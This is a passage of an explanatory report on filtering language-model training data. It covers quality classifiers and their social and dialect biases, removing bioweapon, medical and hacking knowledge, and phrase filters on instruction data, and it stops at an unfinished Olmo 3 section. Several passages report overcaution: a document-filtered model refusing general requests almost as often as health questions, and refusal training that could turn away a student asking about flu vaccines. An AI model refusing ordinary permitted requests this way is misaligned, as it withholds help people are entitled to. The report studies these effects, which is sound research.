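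Other developers replace the reference set with written instructions. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, was trained to predict the scores Llama 3 70B gave pages for educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a cut-off of 3 kept 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, while a cut-off of 2 kept 5.4 trillion. With this method, "quality" means what the instructions describe, as interpreted by the model doing the scoring. Scores also depend somewhat on style, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed by rewriting pages to look like Wikipedia. In the DataComp-LM tests, a model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3 on MMLU, and one trained on the same amount of DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8.

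### Why filtering helps

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the usual explanation for why developers look for web pages that resemble a reference set, and found it mostly wrong. The explanation is that developers would like to train on the reference set itself, but it is too small.

One study scored RedPajama-V2, a large collection of web text, against five reference sets. It then trained small models on the top-scoring pages, keeping a smaller fraction each time but always enough that no page was repeated in training. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filter tightened. The strictest filter did worse when the reference set was math pages, perhaps because the pages it selected were too specialized. The models' ability to predict the reference set improved at first and then declined, except when the reference set was ARC-Easy.

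The reason lies in what the classifier computes. If it is as accurate as possible, and trained on equal numbers of both kinds of text, its score for a page *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) / (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*))

where *p*ref and *p*web are how common such a page is in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose that chatty advice makes up 10% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while worked science explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. The ratio is 1 for the advice and 100 for the science. A strict filter keeps the science and discards the advice, though the reference set has ten times as much advice. A model trained on the result will be good at science explanations and bad at predicting much of the reference set.

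To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues split one reference set, KnowledgePile, into tenths by score. As the filter tightened, the models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and sharply worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the part that resembled the science test. Fine-tuning a larger model on that tenth improved its science accuracy, but fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set didn't.

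They also sampled web pages so that the mix matched the reference set, which is what the usual explanation describes. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of questions with model-written answers, models trained on these pages predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on classifier-selected pages, but did worse on the science questions.

One of their experiments tested the effect of having plentiful good reference text. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web collection, then trained a second classifier with this large set as its reference and selected the top 1% of pages. A model trained directly on the new reference set answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly, and a model trained on the pages selected by the second classifier answered 53.8%. Some of that gain may reflect a stricter filter, since the second selection kept far fewer pages. But *DataComp-LM*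 also suggests that well-filtered web text can be better training data than traditional reference sources. Mixing Wikipedia, books, academic papers and similar sources into web text raised the CORE score for C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered it for the more carefully filtered DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering works mainly by removing bad pages. The cut-off for OLMo 2's web data, which Shi and colleagues give as a fastText score of 0.01811, fits this conclusion. Taken at face value, the formula above implies that a page just over the cut-off is about 54 times as typical of ordinary web text as of the reference set. Such a page is still kept because nine out of ten pages look even less like a helpful answer.

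### Whether a higher score means better data

If the score measured quality in a general sense, high-scoring pages should be better material to learn from, even for a model that will later face worse text. Nait Saada and colleagues turned this into a test. They call a clean dataset "better data-conditioned" than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts *the dirty data* at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data itself:

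loss(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ loss(trained on dirty, tested on dirty)

Loss here measures prediction error. With perfect training this could hardly happen, because no training data would work better than the text used in the test. But training is imperfect, and clean examples may teach the basics of a language faster.

They first tried the test on data where the right answer was obvious. They built collections in which different shares of the documents had their words shuffled. Models trained on collections with fewer shuffled documents mostly did better, even on collections with more of them. The main exception was the model trained on the collection with no shuffling, presumably because it had no shuffled pages to learn from. Estimates for larger models and longer training showed much the same pattern.

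The pattern disappeared when the researchers sorted real web pages by their OpenOrca quality score. Training on high-scoring pages didn't speed up learning on low-scoring ones. When they divided the pages into separate bands, training on the middle bands worked better than training on either the bottom 30% or the top 5%. A model could learn to predict the highest-scoring pages better by training on average ones, possibly because the average pages were more varied. So the score doesn't rank pages from worse to better, though it does pick out pages that help with certain tests, which is what developers want from it.

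The classifier also learned by accident to treat shortness as a sign of quality, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. Removing the short texts from the reference set didn't remove the bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also chose web examples of matching length.

A flawed quality score does more damage the more strictly a developer filters by it. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested this with a filter like GPT-3's, training models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of text at each of six levels of strictness. Aggressive filtering lowered performance on many tasks, and a shortage of data can't explain the drop because the amount of text was always the same. The paper suggests that optimizing too hard for a proxy measure harms the real goal.

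He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, found something similar with newer scores. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and the models trained only on the top-scoring text did worst. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety among the top-scoring pages. When they ranked pages by an average of several scores, sampling from the top 700 billion tokens instead of taking the top 100 billion improved results on four tests but lowered them by about seven points on ARC-Easy. This suggests that strict filtering can help models answer school science questions while weakening their common sense.

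There is no general rule for how much to keep. In *DataComp-LM*, training on the top-scoring 10% of pages worked better than training on the top 20%, but Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in the best fraction as they varied model size and training length. Mohri and colleagues' larger models eventually did better on raw text than on filtered text. Filtering may be best seen as a way to get more from a limited training budget.

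### Whose writing scores well

A score that favors text resembling Wikipedia or links popular on Reddit will also favor the people who write that way. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *AboutMe* using the "about" pages where website owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six were quality filters from the era of GPT-3 and the first Llama, and four were tests for English.

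The table shows their results for four quality classifiers that differ only in the reference set. If a classifier ignored occupation, each figure would be about 10%.

| Reference set | Most often in the top 10% | Most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books | correspondent, 38% | home inspector, 33% |
| OpenWebText | game developer, 43% | home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondent, 32% | quilter, 25% |
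| Wikipedia | laureate, 35% | wedding planner, 21% |

These preferences are mostly about subject matter. Reddit users link to a lot of pages about software, so a classifier trained on those links rates programmers' pages highly. In a statistical analysis of several traits together, topic generally mattered more to the quality scores than the owner's continent or whether the site belonged to an individual or an organization. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

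The filters did not always favor privileged sources. Nearly all of them preferred pages by individuals to pages by organizations, even on the same topic, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the classifiers to prefer organizations' edited prose. A country's wealth didn't predict how its pages scored. The regional gaps were clearest in the tests for whether a page is in English. One of these was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because Eastern Asian pages often mix English with other languages.

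Scores also depend on how a filter uses its reference set. Two filters used Wikipedia, one as a classifier and the other by measuring how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia. Their average scores for different topics were only weakly correlated (0.38).

Gururangan and colleagues (2022) had earlier isolated the effect of social background more directly by running a copy of GPT-3's filter on US high school newspapers. These are all the same kind of publication, so their subject matter should differ less than a quilter's and a game developer's. The filter was more likely to rate articles high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and urban areas. Its ratings didn't match factual accuracy or literary acclaim, so the gap is hard to defend as a side effect of detecting better writing.

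Both studies concern older reference sets, and a classifier trained on chatbot instructions may not favor the same text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the school newspaper study when it discusses this bias.

The best newer evidence is about dialect. Thirteen of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested on web pages favored White-aligned English over African American English. Oddly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference material. The researchers' classifier assigned about 0.03% of pages in FineWeb to African American English, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the part selected for educational value. Some of this thirtyfold drop is probably appropriate, because the classifier mislabels lists of search terms as African American English, and an educational filter should remove those lists.

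### Carrying a classifier into other languages

Most languages have far less trusted text than English, which makes it hard to build a separate classifier for each. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier trained on one language can score text in another. Their classifier takes its input from XLM-RoBERTa, a model that converts texts in about 100 languages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. A classifier trained to recognize high-quality Swedish text in this form can also score French text.

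The models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. In Chinese, average accuracy was 40.2% without filtering, 41.9% with a classifier trained only on Chinese, and 42.4% with one trained on many languages. The Spanish figures were 36.4%, 37.5% and 38.6%. The multilingual classifier's small advantage over the single-language classifiers may come from its larger and more varied reference set rather than from pooling languages.

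More surprisingly, a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as the French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88, and the model trained on its selection had the higher average accuracy. Turki and colleagues can't tell whether the classifier detected something like coherent, informative prose or just formatting that the reference sets share across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles and instruction data. If it detected formatting, the method would still be useful, but it would carry the biases of those sources into every language.

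Developers also need to check such classifiers on the high-quality pages they are meant to find. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes two Arabic quality classifiers that had high accuracy on a test set but didn't correctly identify a single high-quality page. A classifier that rejects every page can still be highly accurate if almost all the test pages are poor. For Romanian, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports consistent gains from further training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pages selected for educational value. The selected pages also covered a different mix of topics in Romanian than in English.

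### Measured gains and assumed losses

Controlled training runs have established that a good quality classifier raises scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, sometimes by a large margin. A DataComp-LM model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of mostly filtered web text plus code and math, scored 63.7 on MMLU, against 45.8 for Llama 2 at the same size. Those two models differ in more than their filters, but the controlled runs, which varied only the filter, also showed gains.

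The skew is also well established, but only in the data. Neither Lucy and colleagues nor Deas and colleagues trained models on the pages their filters kept, so it is an assumption that a model trained with the OpenWebText filter serves quilters or home inspectors worse than game developers. The assumption may be false for many subjects, because a training set of trillions of tokens can still contain plenty of pages about home inspection after a filter has removed most of them.

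Models may get worse in areas where the filter leaves very little text. In the KnowledgePile experiment, models got worse at predicting the kinds of text that score low, even when that text came from a trusted collection. *FineVision* (2025) cites 2024 research on models trained on images with captions. Keeping only English captions raised those models' scores on Western-centered tests but weakened their cultural understanding and their performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. Because that research tested a language filter on a different kind of model, it shows that this trade-off can happen but doesn't show that quality classifiers cause it.

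Developers who choose a filter by its test scores will have trouble telling whether it harms a model's understanding of African American English. Deas and colleagues point out that the standard tests of language understanding are unlikely to contain the dialect. A filter could remove nearly all of it from the training data, make the model worse at understanding it, and still score best in every comparison used to choose a filter.

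## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Word lists and quality filters accidentally change what a model knows. Some developers also filter training data specifically to keep a model from learning a subject, such as how to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Training a finished model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in place. The case for filtering is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because anyone can then modify the model and nobody can recall it.

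Filtering out dangerous knowledge is harder than filtering for quality. A quality filter can still work if it misses half of the well-written pages, but a developer who wants a model to know nothing about weaponizing viruses has to find nearly every page on the subject, and would still like the model to learn the rest of biology.

### A blocklist backed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues built a filter of this kind and trained models on the remaining data. They targeted the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio instead of working with real weapons instructions. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote about topics such as bioterrorism and the genetic modification of viruses. Its questions are harmless in themselves, but someone who can answer them knows things that would help in making a weapon.

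The first stage is a text search for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of pretraining pages contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The remaining pages go to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model. It reads each page in chunks and estimates the probability that a chunk contains the target knowledge. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter removes the page. Because the classifier reads so few pages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

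To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues started with 15,231 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had marked as relevant. They had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The same model then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also compared these papers with general biology papers, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the papers marked as relevant. That left 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells".

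The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents. Nearly all the expert-labeled ones were scientific papers, and dangerous knowledge on the web may look quite different. So they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged.

### How accurate the blocklist was

On the researchers' test sets, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44 to 58%. Both were probably lower on real web pages.

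The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test set, so none could count as a miss. The recall figure therefore covers only scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. It doesn't measure how many web pages discuss the same subjects in plainer words and get past the blocklist.

The precision figures come from test sets in which more than a third of the documents were dangerous, a far higher share than on the web. The Llama labels allow a more realistic estimate. Llama labeled 74,865 flagged web pages and marked 8,538 of them, or 11%, as containing the target knowledge. The classifier, with its threshold set at 0.5, removed 0.94% of all pretraining pages, which is also 11% of the 8.42% that the blocklist had flagged. The two estimates aren't independent, since the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. But if they are roughly right, a blocklist used alone deletes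 about eight harmless pages for every dangerous one, or about 30 million harmless pages in this collection of 410 million.

Requiring two matches spares many pages that C4's single-match rule would delete, but long pages are still the most likely to be flagged. If one token in 10,000 is on the list, as in the earlier example, a two-match rule flags about 0.09% of pages with 427 tokens and 26% of pages with 10,000 tokens. The longer pages are about 300 times as likely to be flagged as the shorter ones, compared with 15 times under a single-match rule. The classifier increases this disparity because a long page has more chunks, and any one of them can get the page removed.

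### What the models learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens were used in a midtraining stage with a lot of scientific text. For the filtered models, they repeated a small part of the data so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

The table compares versions of the filter. "Blocklist" means the researchers deleted every flagged page, and "two-stage" means they kept flagged pages that the classifier cleared. The first test of dangerous biology is ordinary multiple choice. The second presents each option to the model separately and takes the one it gives the highest probability as its answer. Guessing scores about 25% on both. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

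| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| blocklist | blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| blocklist | two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| two-stage | two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| two-stage | blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

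All four filters worked. The filtered models did little better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. The blocklist alone gave the lowest average on the two tests of dangerous knowledge and the lowest general average, but the gaps between the filters were small. In midtraining, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the two-stage filter removed 5% because its classifier kept almost half of what the blocklist had flagged.

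Some of the differences are probably noise. The model in the third row scored seven points higher than the unfiltered model on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. It's hard to see why removing virology text would help with that. If scores can move by seven points for unrelated reasons, a change of one or two points on MMLU is weak evidence of the filter's effect.

WMDP is also an unusually favorable test for this filter, because the papers used to build the blocklist include the sources of WMDP's questions. The filter may do worse against dangerous knowledge that those papers don't cover.

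### Whether it is safer to remove too much

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of overfiltering because they were more concerned about missing dangerous pages than about removing harmless ones. Their results seem to support that choice. The blocklist alone discarded almost a tenth of the documents, most of them apparently harmless, but the general average fell by only half a point.

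I would accept that conclusion for common sense, reading and most school subjects, but not for medicine or the parts of biology closest to the knowledge being filtered out.

Judging by the sample of listed terms, the removed tenth of the web is rich in immunology, vaccine research and infectious disease. MMLU has 57 topics, and if each counts equally, losing ten points on one of them lowers the average by less than 0.2 points. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because those topics overlap with the target. A model could therefore get noticeably worse at explaining how a vaccine works without any of these scores showing it.

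The harm from overfiltering also depends on model size. A model that scores 45% on MMLU is weak in advanced immunology even without filtering, so overfiltering does it little harm. A larger model trained on the same pages might have learned the subject, and overfiltering would harm it more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may affect behavior in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure.

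The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the missing documents. This would partly make up for the missing knowledge, though a model reading a few documents is a poor substitute for one that learned the field.

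### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the researchers describe as a 33% reduction.

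The drop is only 2.9 percentage points, but guessing alone would score about 25%, so the researchers measure how much of the score above chance survives:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Subtracting chance is reasonable, because otherwise even a model that was only guessing would show a reduction of just 26%. But it also makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a reported margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are independent standard errors, the reduction is about 33%, plus or minus 6 percentage points.

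A model without the dangerous knowledge would also probably score above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, and that three language models could all pick the right option for 32% of the questions from the answer choices alone. Some of the 8.7 points above chance may therefore come from good guessing, which a filter can't remove.

The same formula applies to *Deep Ignorance*, which removed the easily guessed questions from its multiple-choice test. The blocklist alone cut the score above chance on that test by 42%, and by 100% when the options were hidden. It also cut the score above chance on MMLU by about 9%, which sounds more serious than the same drop expressed as 1.7 points. Reports that measure a filter's benefit this way should also use the formula for losses on other tests.

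### Choosing a classifier and a threshold

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding dangerous documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model at the time. They had no labeled documents, so they had Claude write some by answering harmless science questions and WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94 and required little enough compute to run on the whole collection.

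They then added a second step in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed documents. This made the filter worse. Models trained on the result did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though Claude had come first in the earlier comparison. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written. Adding the list of names to the small classifier didn't consistently help either, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of those pages.

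Adding a second stage doesn't necessarily improve a filter. If that stage can only restore pages the first one flagged, it raises precision when the restored pages are harmless and lowers recall when they are dangerous. A developer can't tell from a high score on artificial examples which will happen.

The threshold matters as much as the classifier, because a stricter one removes more dangerous pages but also more harmless ones. In Anthropic's runs, aggressive filtering mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. The 33% reduction came from a threshold at which the researchers found no significant loss in science, prose, code, math or general knowledge, but other thresholds gave different trade-offs.

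In principle, a developer could set the threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. Let *H* be the cost of keeping a dangerous page, *C* the cost of losing a harmless one, and *p* the probability that a page is dangerous. Removing the page is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* used a threshold of 0.0105. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, that amounts to treating a missed dangerous page as about 94 times as bad as a lost harmless page. With a threshold of 0.5, which weights the two errors equally, the filter would have removed 2% of midtraining documents instead of 5%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it surely differs between a page about breeding mosquitoes and one about making a virus spread more easily.

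### Removing words instead of pages

Like C4's word list, these filters delete whole pages, so an article about growing vegetables indoors could disappear because of one sentence about *E. coli*.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant tokens. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving biology. One method, loss masking, lets the model read the medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. The other, token removal, also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

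Deleting a 1,000-token page because 50 of its tokens are medical also removes 950 harmless tokens, which a perfect token filter would keep. Rathi and Radford tested whether this matters in practice by training models of 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered between 3 and 50% of the tokens. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered models were better at predicting biology text.

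The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, it was about 1/30. These comparisons favor token filtering somewhat, because it directly stops the model from being trained to predict the words in the test. However, the filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in most other subjects. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to the filtered material.

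Token filtering needs a label for every token, and experts can't provide those by hand. Rathi and Radford labeled a sample using another model's internal features, some of which respond to medical content, and then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

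That supports the concern about underfiltering. It also gives developers with a poor classifier a reason to set a strict threshold. Rathi and Radford found that strict filtering could work well with enough scale, because larger models can still learn harmless subjects from the remaining data. But strict filtering also lowered performance in every area, so a developer can make up for a bad classifier this way only by paying for more training and accepting somewhat worse performance on other subjects.

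### Teaching a model to decline what it never learned

Filtering can remove a model's knowledge of a subject without stopping it from answering questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's study, the token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer may welcome nonsense answers on dangerous subjects, but a refusal would be more honest and easier to predict.

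Models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognizing toxicity, so a model trained without medical text might not recognize medical questions well enough to learn to refuse them. To test this, Rathi and Radford took 1.8-billion-parameter models that already had chat training and fine-tuned them on health questions paired with one-sentence refusals and general requests paired with normal answers. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds and tested the models on new prompts of both kinds.

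The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in refusals of general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model failed to distinguish between the two kinds of request, refusing general ones almost as often as health questions.

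Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeds because it only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder because a toxic sentence can consist of words the model has often seen in harmless contexts. They tested this explanation by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. Classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations could tell medical text from other text almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

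A model can therefore learn to decline questions about a subject it was kept from learning, but the refusal covers the whole subject. For example, it would be hard to teach a model that was kept from learning medicine to discuss headaches but not infections. A real filter for biological weapons might remove much of virology, and a model trained to refuse questions about the removed material could turn away a student asking how flu vaccines work. The experiment also used test questions from the same source as the training questions, so it doesn't show how the models would treat medical questions phrased in other ways.

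### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied data filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. According to a Reuters story, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices for rewards. Moonshot said it had kept the model's general coding skills and didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

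The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This doubled the model's failure rate but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over the earlier Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

One likely reason is that the removal came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it would have kept whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. Another is that hacking draws on general programming skill. Facts about a particular virus may appear in a small share of documents, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the skill needed to exploit them, and no developer of a coding model would remove programming from its data.

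Moonshot's coding results show no obvious damage. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2%. Both results reflect extra training as well as any harm from the removal, so they can't isolate that harm. Measuring it would require comparing K3.1 Pro with the version that scored 90.5% on hacking, ideally including on defensive work such as finding and repairing vulnerabilities, where side effects seem most likely.

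The released model is still good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model was the first with published weights to match Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot's filter may have kept its model from doing even better, but the model still reached a level of skill that only closed models had reached a few months earlier.

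## Cleaning instruction data by matching phrases

Pretraining filters mostly affect what a model knows. A fine-tuning example shows the model how to respond to a request, so filtering these examples can also remove a way of responding, such as apologizing or asking for more information. Fine-tuning sets are also much smaller than pretraining sets. Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, learned from about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples.

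Language models write most of the answers in recent fine-tuning sets, and a model trained on another model's answers tends to pick up that model's habits. Developers therefore search the data for the "teacher" model's refusals, constant apologies, endless repetition, switches into another language, and claims to be another company's chatbot. Phrase lists and regular expressions find these easily, but the same words and characters also appear in good answers.

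### Early keyword rules

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own fine-tuning data, starting from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They discarded instructions that were too long, too short or too similar to earlier ones. They also excluded any containing words such as "image", "picture" and "graph", because language models of the time usually couldn't process images. That rule would remove "Describe this picture", but also a question about graph theory or a prompt that begins "Picture a world without money", and it would miss "What is wrong with my drawing?"

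These rules left many errors in the data. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one example for each, and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable answer. A rule about words or length can't detect a false answer. Even so, fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. A model can evidently learn to follow instructions from quite faulty examples, which weakens the case for deleting many good examples to remove a few bad ones. The test compared plain GPT-3 with the whole method, so it doesn't show what the keyword rule contributed.

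Meta used a gentler rule for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the mostly model-written data from early rounds contained too many emojis and exclamation points, and its tone was too apologetic. The developers balanced the proportion of answers containing "I'm sorry" or "I apologize" in the dataset rather than deleting them all.

One way to do this is to delete apologetic answers at random. If they make up 10% of the data and the developer wants 2%, keeping about 18% of them is enough:

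(0.10 × 0.184) / (0.10 × 0.184 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

The training data would still contain some apologies, including some for real mistakes. But random deletion removes the same fraction of appropriate apologies as of groveling ones, so it changes how often the model apologizes without teaching it when an apology is appropriate.

### The WizardLM comparison

WizardLM was a 2023 chat model, made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Another developer retrained it without the answers that contained "alignment / moralizing", so that people could add alignment separately. Simon Willison (2023), in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, compared the two versions of the data and found that the filter had removed 15,026 examples, or 21%. (Confusingly, the filtered file has "unfiltered" in its name.)

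Willison looked at random samples of ten removed examples and soon found some that seemed to have been excluded by accident. In one, the prompt was a request for the most frequent digit in a text, but the text was missing. The response consisted of an apology, an explanation that the question couldn't be answered without the text, and a request for the text. This was a good response, but it was removed because it contained "I'm sorry," which was on the filter's list of phrases.

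The list also included "respectful", "morally", "my purpose" and "I'm an". These would match advice on writing a respectful email to a landlord, an essay about a morally ambiguous hero, and a sample cover letter that begins "I'm an accountant". If the script also matched parts of words, "I'm an" would catch "I'm angry" and "I'm anxious".

The file sizes that Willison gives also suggest that many of the removed examples were full answers that happened to contain a listed phrase. The original file was 130 megabytes and the filtered one 95, so the removed examples averaged about 2,300 bytes and the remaining ones about 1,700. Refusals are usually short, so removing mostly refusals would probably have raised the average. Long prompts may explain part of the difference, but longer answers are also more likely to contain a listed phrase, which is why C4's word list removed long pages disproportionately.

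Willison didn't count the mistakes in his samples, so the comparison doesn't give a false-positive rate. The filter removed 21% of the examples, including an unknown number of moralizing ones that the developer meant to remove.

### What the remaining examples teach

Suppose 1,000 prompts in a dataset leave out something the model needs, and the teacher asks for it in 700 cases and guesses in the other 300. If a phrase filter removes 80% of the questions because they begin with an apology, and none of the guesses, 140 questions and 300 guesses remain. The share of incomplete prompts answered with a question falls from 70% to 32%, so guessing becomes the usual response even though the filter added no bad examples.

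Phrase filters could also delete answers that state a model's limits. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes Dromedary, a model whose developers gave it written principles to follow, including one about requests that need real-time information. In one example, Dromedary answers a request for directions by saying that "as an AI language model" it has no access to GPS or traffic information, and suggests using a navigation app or asking a local resident. A filter that deleted every answer with that opening phrase would delete this one, but might keep an answer that gave a made-up route in response to a similar request.

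A model trained on the filtered data would therefore probably guess more often and admit its limits less often. This is an inference, because Willison didn't train any models. The effect may be small, since later preference training can teach a model to ask questions. A fair test would train one model on the 54,974 remaining WizardLM examples and another on 54,974 examples drawn at random from the original file, then compare their responses to prompts with missing information.

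### Nemotron 3 Nano's filters

NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with 31.6 billion parameters, on more than 18 million examples. Many of the answers came from other developers' models, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's open-weight model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the company audited its model-written data and found that both the reasoning and the final answers from some models occasionally favored particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives.

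NVIDIA responded with keyword and regular-expression filters, removing every example that matched patterns such as "our nation/party" and "our values". This is sensible because an assistant has no nation or party, so a model that says "our party" in its own voice has probably copied the phrase from somewhere. But pattern matching doesn't distinguish between a model speaking for itself and one writing a speech that a user asked for.

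The company also removed reasoning that repeated short runs of words, either close together or across the whole text. It had found such repetition to be a strong sign of malformed or poor reasoning.

NVIDIA used a Qwen model to translate English training data into five languages, and excluded samples whose output included a statement that the model couldn't translate the text. This refusal filter is likely to be much more precise than the WizardLM list, because when the task is always translation, such a statement is nearly always a failure. NVIDIA also ran a language detector and dropped samples that weren't mostly in the target language. This could remove a good French answer that consists mainly of code, since the translation step left code unchanged.

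Nano isn't NVIDIA's latest model, since the company published *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) the following June.

### Olmo 3's filters

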